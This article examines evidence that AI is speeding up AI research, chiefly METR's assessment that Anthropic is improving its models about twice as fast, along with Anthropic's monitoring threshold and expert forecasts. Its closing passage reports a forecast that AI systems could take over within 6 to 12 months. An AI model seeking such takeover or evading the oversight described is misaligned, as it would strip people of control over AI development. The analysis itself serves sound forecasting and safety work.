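The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated. But according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. As with computer chips, rising costs don't show that r is below 1.

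### The case that the loop is gaining strength

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Few would dispute that it is starting to happen if the term is defined loosely. His claim matters more as testimony about how strong the feedback loop is, since he sees data that Naam can't.

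The same month, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others also took rapid automation seriously in a joint paper, noting that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May, Clark had put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Such forecasts extend a trend in the length of tasks AI can finish, but the agents in the Kirgis study didn't fail for lack of time.

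The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason why that failure may not last. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in that a tireless and very capable worker can find many results that people have missed. The comparison works well for the parts of AI research where a quick test can show whether an idea works, but less well for deciding which questions are worth months of computing time.

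### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

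METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

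Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, making its recent progress look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Since GPT-5, the best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen no faster than its trend since 2024.

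Part of the difference comes from unreleased models in METR's data, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The newer models make that argument much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this judgement very uncertain.

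This guess gives a second estimate of the feedback gain. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI supplies 0.8 out of 2, or 40 per cent of current progress. In the simple model, AI's share equals k once improvement has settled, so k would be about 0.4. If the pace has instead risen to 1.3, METR's low figure, the share is 18 per cent, and if it has risen to 3, METR's high figure, the share is 53 per cent. These shares leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. They also understate k if progress is still speeding up, because AI's contribution then lags behind the total.

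Employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A twelvefold gain in labour can be consistent with a twofold gain in progress. If labour is a third of research effort, twelve times as much labour raises the total about 2.3 times.

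But people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI and still believed it had sped them up. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended surveying more staff and found that the company had counted a missing answer as negative. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so the doubling since Mythos 5 is more informative than the figure itself.

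METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers mostly can't check this finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

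### How much warning the measurements give

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its own threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress through AI-assisted research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what current ones had done. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, that model probably hasn't met it.

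The threshold is well short of the point where improvement sustains itself. In the simple model, a doubling caused entirely by AI corresponds to a k of 0.5. It is still a large change from February, when few people outside the company saw any acceleration.

Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. Fast progress appeals to investors, but crossing the threshold commits the company to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. METR's work is valuable because METR has neither incentive, although it also relied on data that Anthropic chose to share.

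Nearly every series is rising. Anthropic's published estimates of its acceleration went from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7 in a later system card, and METR's figure of 1.9 followed in November. Some of that rise comes from adding newer models to the data, so it doesn't mean progress sped up by a quarter in six weeks. The measures also mostly cover tasks with clear answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that AI could quickly get better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities grow at their old pace.

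Outsiders learned late about the acceleration that began around October 2025. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged from public evidence that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. By the time METR published its figure, Anthropic had been progressing at roughly the new pace for a year.

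If k keeps rising gradually from about 0.4, the companies, at least, should see the threshold coming. If k reached 0.7 and nothing else changed, progress would settle at four times its pre-2025 pace. A single modification that took k well above 1 would give no such warning.

Even if people can see recursive self-improvement coming, they could have little time before it arrives. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he gives a less than 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also reports a forecast from Christiano, who has argued since 2018 that takeoff will be continuous. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.
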